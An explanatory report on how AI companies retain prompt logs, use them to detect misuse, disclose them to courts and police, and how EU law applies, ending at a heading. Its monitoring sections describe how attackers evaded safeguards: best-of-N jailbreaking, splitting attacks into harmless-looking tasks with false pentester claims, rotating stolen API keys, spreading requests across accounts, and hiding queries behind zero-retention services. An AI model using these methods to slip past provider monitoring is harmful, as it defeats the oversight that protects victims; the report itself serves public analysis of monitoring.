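# Prompt logs at AI providers: retention, misuse detection, lawful access and privacy

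## What AI providers record, how long they keep it and who can obtain it

A prompt log is an AI company's record of a user's conversations with its model. It contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs and the account data attached to both. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on the companies' servers, so each prompt has to reach the provider in readable form before the model can answer it. The model usually answers within seconds or minutes, but the provider normally keeps the text for weeks or years. It does so because users want to reopen old chats, the company may want to train its next model on them, and its safety staff want to know who is misusing the product.

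Stored conversations can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single message, such as a fraud scheme spread over hundreds of innocuous requests. But police, intelligence agencies, opponents in a lawsuit and hackers can obtain the same records, and a longer retention period (the time a provider keeps a record before deleting it) leaves more for them to find. In 2024, Google emailed customers that it would start logging paid use of the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models. According to the email, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), the logs would be used only to detect abuse and "for required legal or regulatory disclosures".

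### What one exchange leaves behind

A tenant who asks ChatGPT how to end a lease early, because a new heart condition makes four flights of stairs too much, tells OpenAI about their health and housing in the prompt alone. OpenAI records the output too. Under its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, the company also collects account information, including the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also receives the IP address, the type of browser and device, and the date and time of each request. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and the internet provider can often match it to a subscriber.

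Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a longer list, which also includes the model's intermediate "thinking" steps, summaries of chats, and "personalized insights" about the user. Google also records location, but coarsens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with the chat.

Providers record even more when people use agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026, which the website ConductAtlas compared with the previous version, treats whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service as part of the user's inputs. If the tenant lets Claude search a mailbox for the lease, any of the landlord's emails that Claude retrieves are logged too, even though the landlord never opened an account or agreed to anything. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can work through a remote browser,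 where it processes page content and the cookies that keep the user logged in to other websites.

The provider then adds its own material to the log. This may include the result from a classifier, a model that scores prompts or outputs for likely misuse. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs for its API, for example, can hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs together. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, authorised employees who review flagged material confirm or correct the automated classification. A log can therefore contain a company's judgement of a user, which may be wrong, alongside the user's own words.

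Lawyers divide these records into content and non-content data. Content is the prompts and outputs. Non-content data describes the account and its use, such as the name, email address and IP addresses. Governments often need stronger legal authority to obtain content. The division doesn't fit prompt logs perfectly, though. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, but a reader could learn a good deal about a conversation from a high self-harm score, even though the score doesn't reproduce any of the text.

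### Who can read it

A provider's own staff can read some conversations. Anthropic bars its employees from accessing users' conversations by default, unless the user agrees to share a chat as feedback or the company needs to review it to enforce its usage policy. Only designated members of its Trust & Safety team have access in a policy review. Google allows broader human review. Its reviewers, who include contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to improve its services, and Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops that use of future chats, unless the user submits feedback, but it does not stop human review to protect "Google, our users, and the public".

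The administrator of a ChatGPT business account may also be able to open an employee's conversations. If an employee asks the work account about a heart condition, the employer might therefore be able to read the question.

Government demands are the most heavily regulated way to obtain user data. Lawful access means government access to this data under legal authority, such as a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. Providers also reserve the right to disclose data to the authorities on their own initiative. OpenAI's European policy permits disclosure if the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. Anthropic's policy already allowed disclosure to protect someone's health and safety. Its July 2026 revision lets the company share data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for any of several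 purposes, including preventing serious harm to people or property.

Private parties can obtain logs through civil litigation. Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents, including stored conversations, from the other side and sometimes from outsiders. Finally, logs can be exposed without any authorized request, when an intruder gets into the servers, an employee copies data, or a faulty feature shows one user's chats to another. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that no transmission over the internet is ever fully secure.

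Deleting a conversation before any of these readers obtain it helps against all of them, because the company can then no longer hand it over or lose it, whatever it has promised about access.

### How long the companies keep it

Published 30-day deletion periods differ in when they start. For business customers who use its API, Anthropic deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For consumers, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Anthropic states no fixed limit for chats the user doesn't delete. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same rule, and archiving a chat doesn't change how long it is kept.

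Unlike the other two, Google deletes consumer chats after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise. In workplace products, the customer mostly decides how long chats are kept. Google Workspace administrators can set a retention period for the whole organisation or keep conversations indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, chats in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise stay until the user deletes them, though Enterprise owners can set their own retention period. Google keeps flagged prompts on a separate schedule for customers who buy Gemini through its cloud business.

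The companies' periods in 2026 were these:

| Provider | Consumer chats | Standard business or API use | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them; also up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | API: up to 30 days. Business chat products: until deleted | Up to 30 days after deletion; business "incognito" chats up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
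| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | API abuse logs: up to 30 days. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise: until deleted, by default | Up to 30 days | No fixed period published |
| Google | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user prefers | Gemini API: 55 days. Workspace: the administrator decides | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Google Cloud: up to 90 days. Consumer chats that a person has reviewed: up to 3 years |

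Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in autumn 2025, together with the option for consumers to let it train on their chats, according to the change log in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Gemini API's 55-day retention period has applied to paying customers since December 13, 2024.

The flagged column does not show a difference in Google's methods. On the Gemini API, Google keeps all users' prompts and outputs for 55 days and searches them for violations. For most models on Google Cloud, it runs the classifiers first and may log a customer's prompts only if the classifiers detect something suspicious. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google are exempt from this logging by default. The cloud method stores far less data, but investigators then have much less to review when a pattern becomes visible only later.

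Google Cloud has stricter rules for models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. For these models, it logs all prompts and responses and stores them for up to 30 days, unless the model's maker has approved the customer for an exemption. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Google must also let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, so both companies can have access to the same conversation.

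OpenAI's 30-day figure for the API covers only abuse monitoring logs. OpenAI separately stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work. If a developer uses OpenAI's service for ongoing conversations, the text stays there until someone deletes it, and so do objects made with the company's Assistants tool. A business that has read only the 30-day figure could easily believe, wrongly, that its customers' older questions have been deleted.

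Some businesses can avoid the standard log through zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store an approved customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. In 2026, providers attached new conditions to ZDR for their most capable models. ZDR already allowed some storage before then. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected match for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention setting. Its servers may also hold encrypted intermediate results from processing a prompt for up to 24 hours so that a repeated prompt runs faster.

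### What happens to one deleted chat

Suppose the tenant had asked Claude the question on a personal account on February 10, 2026, and deleted the chat on March 1. The chat would disappear from the chat history immediately. Anthropic would then have 30 days to remove it from its back-end storage, so the text would ordinarily be gone by March 31.

Several things could have happened before March 1 to change that.

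If the tenant clicked the thumbs-up button, Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to store the entire related conversation. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so it could keep this chat until early 2031. Many people probably click the button without knowing that this can save a copy of their conversation.

If the tenant has allowed training, Anthropic can keep the chat in de-identified form in its training pipelines for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company unlinks such a chat from the user's ID before anyone reviews it. Deleting the chat stops Anthropic from using it to train future models, but does not affect training runs already under way or models already trained. OpenAI is more explicit about the stored copy, stating that its 30-day deletion does not cover a chat it has already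 de-identified and separated from the account.

A classifier may have flagged the conversation, correctly or not. For example, it might mistakenly flag a harmless question about heart medication and overdose. Anthropic may then keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Counting from the day of the exchange, it could keep the text until February 2028 and the scores until February 2033, so for five years it could have the scores without the text. Even if the tenant has opted out of training, Anthropic uses flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, to enforce its policies and for safety research.

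Google keeps Gemini chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. If the tenant had used Gemini and a reviewer had read the chat before March 1, deleting it would not have removed the reviewed copy. Google says it has disconnected these chats from the user's account, so deleting the account's activity doesn't affect them. This protects the user's privacy but takes away their control over the reviewed copy.

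All three companies keep data for longer when legally required to, and Anthropic also does so to resolve disputes. Users may learn of a legal requirement only afterwards. In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

Copies may also exist outside the chat. If the tenant uploaded the lease to ChatGPT and the file went into the account's Library, deleting the conversation does not delete the file. Anything a model sent to a connected service, such as a calendar or an email provider, is subject to that service's rules. If the tenant formally requests erasure, OpenAI keeps a record of the request to prove that it complied.

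Each of these exceptions is unsurprising on its own, but together they mean that a user who deletes a chat can't know whether it will be gone within a month. The user may never learn most of the facts that decide this, such as a classifier's score, a reviewer's choice of sample or a judge's order.

### The storage arithmetic

How much a provider holds at any moment follows from a simple rule. If a company takes in *d* conversations a day and deletes each one after *T* days, then once the system has been running for longer than *T* days the stored volume *V* settles at

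*V* = *d* × *T*

because every day one day's worth arrives and one day's worth expires. With a million conversations a day, 30 days of retention means 30 million conversations in storage. Five years is about 1,826 days, which means 1.8 billion. The ratio is 1,826 / 30, or about 61. A hacker or a court order that reaches the whole store finds 61 times as much, and a demand about one person who chats every day turns up five years of that person's life instead of a month.

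The same rule applies to a user's own settings. A Gemini user who keeps the default 18-month setting has about 548 days of chats on file at any time. Temporary chats last three days, so someone who uses only those has a record about 1/180 the size.

When retention periods differ, the chats a provider keeps longest make up a disproportionate share of what it stores. If a tenth of users allow training, with five-year retention, and everybody else's chats last 30 days, the average retention is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1,826, or about 210 days. The store is seven times as large as it would be if every chat lasted 30 days, and the consenting tenth account for 87% of it. If classifiers flag 1% of conversations and the provider keeps those for two years and the rest for 30 days, flagged material grows to about a fifth of everything stored. Flagged chats are also the ones an investigator would most like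 to read. The one-tenth and 1% shares are invented for illustration.

The factor of 61 assumes constant traffic, but AI traffic has been growing fast. If daily volume doubles every year, most of a five-year store is recent material and the ratio drops to between 17 and 18. More importantly, the formula requires a retention period *T*, and ordinary chats in ChatGPT and Claude have none unless the user deletes them. The store of undeleted chats therefore keeps growing and never reaches a steady state.

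### What European law requires

The European Union limits how long companies may keep personal data but lets them set the exact period. Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The organisation must be able to justify the period it chooses. It must also tell people what the period is or, where it can't, which criteria it uses to set one. For banned accounts and content, OpenAI's European policy lists criteria, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from disclosure, instead of a fixed period.

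Article 17 of the GDPR adds a right to erasure, which lets a person require a company to delete personal data when, among other grounds, the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose or the person withdraws the consent the company relied on. Anthropic promises in its policy to respond to GDPR requests within one calendar month, with up to two more months for complex cases.

The right to erasure has exceptions, some of which match the providers' own. A company may refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims, which covers the court order and the lawsuit. Article 17 has no general exception for catching misuse, so a provider that keeps a flagged chat for two years has to argue that it still needs the text for that purpose, or that its reasons outweigh the user's objection. That argument looks strong for a suspected fraudster but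 much weaker for our tenant with the heart condition, whose chat a classifier flagged by mistake, and weaker still if an employee has already reviewed and corrected the flag.

The GDPR doesn't apply to data that no longer relate to an identifiable person, but removing the user ID from a chat may not be enough to meet that standard. A conversation that mentions a street, an employer and a rare illness may identify a person without naming them. Whether a de-identified copy kept for five years for training counts as personal data therefore depends on what the user typed and how well the provider's filters removed identifying details.

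The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires records to be kept, but only for some systems. Its high-risk category includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace what went wrong. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

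An ordinary chatbot conversation falls outside these rules. No EU law requires chatbot providers to store everyone's prompts the way telephone companies once had to store everyone's call records, under rules that the EU's highest court has since cut back. But the rules do apply to a firm that builds a tool on Claude's API to rank job applicants. Anthropic's copy of a request will normally expire within 30 days, while the firm must log how the tool operated and keep that log for at least six months. The Act does not say that the log must contain the full text of each prompt, but a firm may well keep that text so that it can explain why it rejected an applicant. The applicants' details would then be in a second store that the AI provider's retention policy does not cover.

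## What stored prompts let a provider detect and deter

A provider can score a prompt for misuse as it arrives, block it if necessary and store nothing. Companies that keep logs for weeks argue that such checks overlook misuse that a user spreads over many requests, and that their investigators need stored prompts to review after an alert. This argument is stronger for some parts of monitoring than for others.

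### From the first check to the ban

Monitoring starts while the user is still waiting for an answer. The provider can stop the exchange if a classifier gives the prompt or the output a high enough score. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. This kind of blocking doesn't require stored prompts, because the classifier needs the text only while scoring it.

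A high score also produces a flag, which contains at least an account number, a time, a type of harm and a score. That is enough to count how often an account sets off the classifier, but not to tell whether a question about overdoses came from a worried heart patient or a poisoner. Someone has to read the question to judge that, so a provider that keeps flags but not prompts must either act on flags it can't check or ignore them.

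The provider then looks for related requests and accounts. Non-content data is often enough, because accounts that share an IP address or a payment card may well belong to the same people. Anthropic uses such data to find networks that resell access to Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Other connections appear only in the text of the prompts. Some propagandists Anthropic banned had reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

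Human investigation depends on stored text more than any other step, because investigators work backwards from a flag or a tip. A tip is of little use if the logs of the events it concerns have been deleted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a lead from Meta, for example, prompted OpenAI to investigate an account, probably Russian, that was writing articles about African politics.

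Stored outputs can matter as much as stored prompts. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators needed a copy of ChatGPT's output to match six of the tweets to posts on X, each from a different account.

A provider needs only an account's identifier to ban it. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations.

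Finally, providers share indicators, such as the IP addresses and web domains a criminal used, so that other companies can look for the same people. Investigators often find these indicators in conversations, but the indicators aren't conversations themselves. Published reports can serve the same purpose. One from Anthropic helped OpenAI connect an influence operation on Claude with an actor OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT the year before.

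### Misuse that no single request reveals

Cross-request monitoring means looking for misuse in the pattern of many requests instead of judging each one alone. Anthropic argues for it in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, giving the examples of repeated variants of one prompt, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. The document explains why Anthropic now keeps prompts sent to its most capable models for 30 days, even for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, though it has temporarily relaxed this rule for some of them.

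The repeated variants belong to an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Suppose each version has a 1% chance. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A provider that sees each refusal separately may not find it suspicious, but 300 in a row are plainly an attack. A computer can send 300 prompts within minutes, so a log kept for a day would expose most attacks of this kind. Detecting them is a good reason to keep text briefly, but it does little to justify keeping it for a month.

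Data extortion takes longer to recognise, because a single command doesn't reveal whether the victim agreed to it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, also scan networks and try out passwords every day, and the criminal's standing instructions to Claude claimed this kind of authorisation. A series of break-ins at unrelated organisations makes that claim much harder to believe.

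Even so, Claude also wrote this criminal's ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. A classifier might have recognised one of those notes without any prompt history, but by then the criminal had already stolen the data. Monitoring across requests offers an earlier warning.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the problem of stolen credentials. Requests made with a company's stolen API key appear to come from the company, and the provider can tell the difference only if it knows how that company normally behaves. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

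Perhaps the best example is a fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026. A China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid for more messages believing that the service was fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. Even a better classifier would therefore have had very little evidence of the fraud if it judged one exchange at a time.

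### How far back a provider needs to look

A month is a long time to store everyone's prompts, so it matters how much a longer log adds. Imagine a campaign that sends four related requests a day for 20 days, 80 in all. Each request is only slightly suspicious: it is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone misusing the model as from an innocent user. Before seeing any requests, the provider puts the odds that an account is misusing the model in this way at one to a million. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds after *n* requests are

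odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × 1.2^*n*

The result depends heavily on how many requests the provider can see together, which is the detection window:

| Detection window | Requests visible together | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | About 2 | 1 to 480,000 |
| 7 days | 28 | About 165 | 1 to 6,100 |
| 30 days | 80 | About 2 million | About 2 to 1 |
| 90 days | 80 | About 2 million | About 2 to 1 |

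With a week of stored requests, the account still looks innocent, but with a month, misuse is more likely than not. Extending the window to 90 days adds nothing, because the campaign ended after 20 days. All the inputs are invented, and a slower campaign would give a different result. At four requests a week, a 30-day window would contain only about 17 requests and multiply the odds of misuse by about 22.

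At odds of two to one, nearly a third of such accounts would be innocent. Those odds justify review by a human investigator but not a ban.

The weakest assumption is that each request is independent evidence. A virologist sends 80 suspicious-looking requests because they work on viruses, so the provider learns less from each later one. A provider that ignored this would accuse many virologists. If the 80 requests provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by 38 instead of 2 million, and the account would look innocent again.

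The example also assumes that all the requests come from one account. People who expect monitoring often spread their work over several accounts, go through resellers, or break a task into harmless-looking pieces. If this campaign used ten accounts, the provider would see eight requests from each, which would multiply the odds by about four. It could keep the logs for years and still miss the campaign unless it linked the accounts.

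A provider could do this arithmetic without storing text, by updating a running score for each account and discarding the prompts. But it could not then reinterpret an early request in light of a later one, and an investigator who received an alarm would have no prompts to read.

### Three investigations

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and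 approved the main steps.

The attack was so sustained that Anthropic eventually detected it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It counted roughly 30 targets, confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

Non-content data would have shown the campaign's speed, at times several operations per second. To identify the targets, investigators almost certainly needed the text, which showed what Claude had scanned and copied. If Anthropic had kept only a day of logs, they would have lost most of the record of whatever happened before the alarm. Detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions, so in this case the log was more useful for warning victims than for protecting them.

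In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments in bulk and sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found posts on X and other sites that used one of the hashtags named in the report, but hardly anyone had engaged with them.

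The status report came about two weeks after the refused plan, so a seven-day log would no longer have contained the plan. OpenAI could still have banned the user, since the report alone described a covert operation. But with both texts, it could establish that its refusal hadn't stopped the campaign, which few providers can ever learn about a refusal.

The blocked chikungunya request led to the most complicated of the three investigations. The request worried Anthropic partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform used a ZDR service to hide what the scientists asked. But its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR service, and in those conversations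 they discussed the scientists as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from these conversations.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that had relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any harm.

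Anthropic appears to have learned more from the channel with logs than from the one without, which is fairly strong evidence that logs help investigators. It's also evidence that a ban may achieve little, because the scientists kept using Claude through ZDR partners and the chikungunya research continued.

Anthropic has also searched logs without starting from a particular suspect. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. This kind of search requires stored data, and most of the people whose work it turned up were apparently doing nothing dangerous.

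### How far to trust the published cases

The companies selected all of these cases for publication. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Neither that count nor the 832 banned accounts includes the misuse the companies missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. They also don't show how many investigations turned out to involve an innocent user.

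The companies have an interest in the conclusions, too. Anthropic argues in its 2026 report that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires some data retention. Three months earlier, it had imposed retention on customers who had paid or negotiated to avoid it. Still, some of the cases are supported by evidence from outside the logs. OpenAI found public posts that matched parts of several of its cases, and outside groups have sometimes found the same operations first. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, tipped Anthropic off about a propagandist in the Central African Republic. The published cases are good evidence that logs can expose serious misuse, but very little can be learned from them about how often that happens.

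### Whether logging deters anyone

A provider can use stored prompts to detect people who have already misused a model. The logs could also deter people from trying, even if no one ever reads them.

Criminologists have found fairly consistently that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In his 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that visible policing deters crime than that longer prison sentences do. This seems encouraging for AI companies, which can't imprison anyone but can increase their chances of noticing misuse.

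The risk of being caught through stored prompts deters only people who know about it. Many users have never read a retention policy, and some of them behave as though no one could see what they type. A few workers in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi returned with a status report two weeks after ChatGPT had refused to help. The log didn't deter this user, who may have known about it and not cared.

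Other people know that they'll probably be caught and have little to lose. If the only penalty is a ban, the expected cost of an attempt is roughly

probability of a ban × cost of a new account

If misuse has a 90% chance of leading to a ban and a new account costs $20, the expected cost of a ban is $18. Messages from Cambodian scammers suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024 was using ChatGPT again the following year. Research on how the certainty of punishment deters people mostly concerns those who face arrest, and it would be surprising if a certain loss of $20 worked as well. A report to the police could make the penalty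 much more severe, at least for people the police can reach.

The third way to avoid logging is to download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and run it on one's own computers, where no provider sees the prompts. The Takaichi user's reports described Chinese police units doing this. Another of Anthropic's cases involved a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude and also ran a model on an internal network. If logging pushes such people from Claude or ChatGPT to a local model, a shift criminologists call displacement, the provider records less misuse, but there may be just as much of it overall.

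However, monitoring does not automatically push misusers to open-weight models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. One group uploaded a report on its strategy for evading detection by social media platforms. Both could have used Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't. Convenience and quality may have mattered more to them than secrecy.

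Displacement can also help if the alternative is worse. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher who was planning risky bird flu experiments to two of its weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. This was the result of blocking, not fear of being logged. The researcher had already used a private server and an anonymous email address to hide.

Logging is most likely to deter people who know about it, use their real names and have something to lose, such as an employee tempted to commit fraud through a work account. It is less likely to deter professional criminals and intelligence agencies, who don't fit that description well. Logging might also discourage law-abiding users, who often do fit it, from asking lawful but embarrassing questions.

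None of these OpenAI and Anthropic reports measures deterrence. They count the accounts the companies caught, so they miss people who decided not to try. A researcher could compare attempted misuse before and after a change in logging, such as Anthropic's introduction of 30-day retention for ZDR customers in June 2026. The number of requests that classifiers blocked might serve as a rough measure. But the comparison would lack a proper baseline for misuse spread over many requests, because Anthropic says it couldn't reliably see that misuse until it started keeping the logs.

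## When a provider reports a user to the police

To warn the people a user may want to hurt, a provider has to make a law enforcement referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative. A ban only removes the user from that company's product. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose account it had flagged for violence but decided against a referral, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

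### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government. OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police.

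On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children, a teacher and herself, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

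Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, promising a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and further work on the referral criteria. OpenAI had already loosened those criteria, and O'Leary wrote that under the new version it would have reported the account it banned in June. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

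### What stored logs could have changed

A longer retention period would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because the company already had the conversations. Its software had found them, and its staff had reviewed them and judged that they fell short of the threshold.

Stored text could have helped later, though. O'Leary dates the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have changed some of them before the killings. If it had then applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported this one in time. But The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported OpenAI as saying that the messages would have gone to the police if the new protocols had been in place before the shootings, which implies that they weren't. Either way, a provider can reconsider an old decision only if it still has the evidence. This is a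 good argument for keeping flagged conversations longer than others, but not for keeping everyone's.

OpenAI failed to connect the second account to the first. It found the second account once the name was public, which suggests that the company had a clue that its detection system hadn't used. The clue may well have been ordinary account data, such as a name or an email address.

No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have received a report, eight months before the attack, about someone who in OpenAI's judgement had not described a credible and imminent plan. They might have visited her or filed the report without acting on it. Eby said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting, which is fair if it means that a referral might have prevented it.

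### How OpenAI's threshold changed

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, described by Gizmodo, human reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI promises to report a user when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary had also used the words "imminent" and "credible" to describe the threshold for a report, which the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet in 2025. Reviewers were looking for planning at that time, but they now look for risk, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon or a date to be reported. Mental-health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.

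It is now hard to tell what OpenAI means by "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, yet OpenAI would now report the account. Either the conversations looked more urgent than they turned out to be, or the company uses the word loosely. An example would have helped, but OpenAI's April post doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge or any other specific case, an omission that Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized.

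OpenAI can also contact people other than the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent without showing them the conversation. In April, it was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These options seem better suited to a user who is mainly a danger to themselves.

Anthropic and Google have given themselves broad permission to report users. Anthropic requires only a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Google's general privacy policy allows disclosure to protect the safety of its users or the public, and its guidance on government requests gives bomb threats, school shootings and kidnappings as examples of emergencies. OpenAI's privacy policy permits disclosure just as broadly, but OpenAI also has a stricter threshold that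 describes when it will act. From the privacy policies alone, Claude and Gemini users can learn that a report is possible but not what would lead to one.

### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the reports, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or say how many arrests and charges followed. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

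The most useful missing number is how many of these people turned out to be harmless. OpenAI may not know this, because the police don't necessarily tell a company how an investigation ended.

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. They must therefore have detained him around June 20, before the quarter began, so his case can't be one of the 200, though the referral may still have protected a child.

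The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his prompts, without ChatGPT's answers. If so, the omission is serious, because a violent prompt can look very different if the model had just proposed a crime story or had spent an hour encouraging the user's delusions. A provider that has stored the whole conversation has little excuse for sending the police only the prompts.

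OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or a count of mistakes.

### What US law allows and requires

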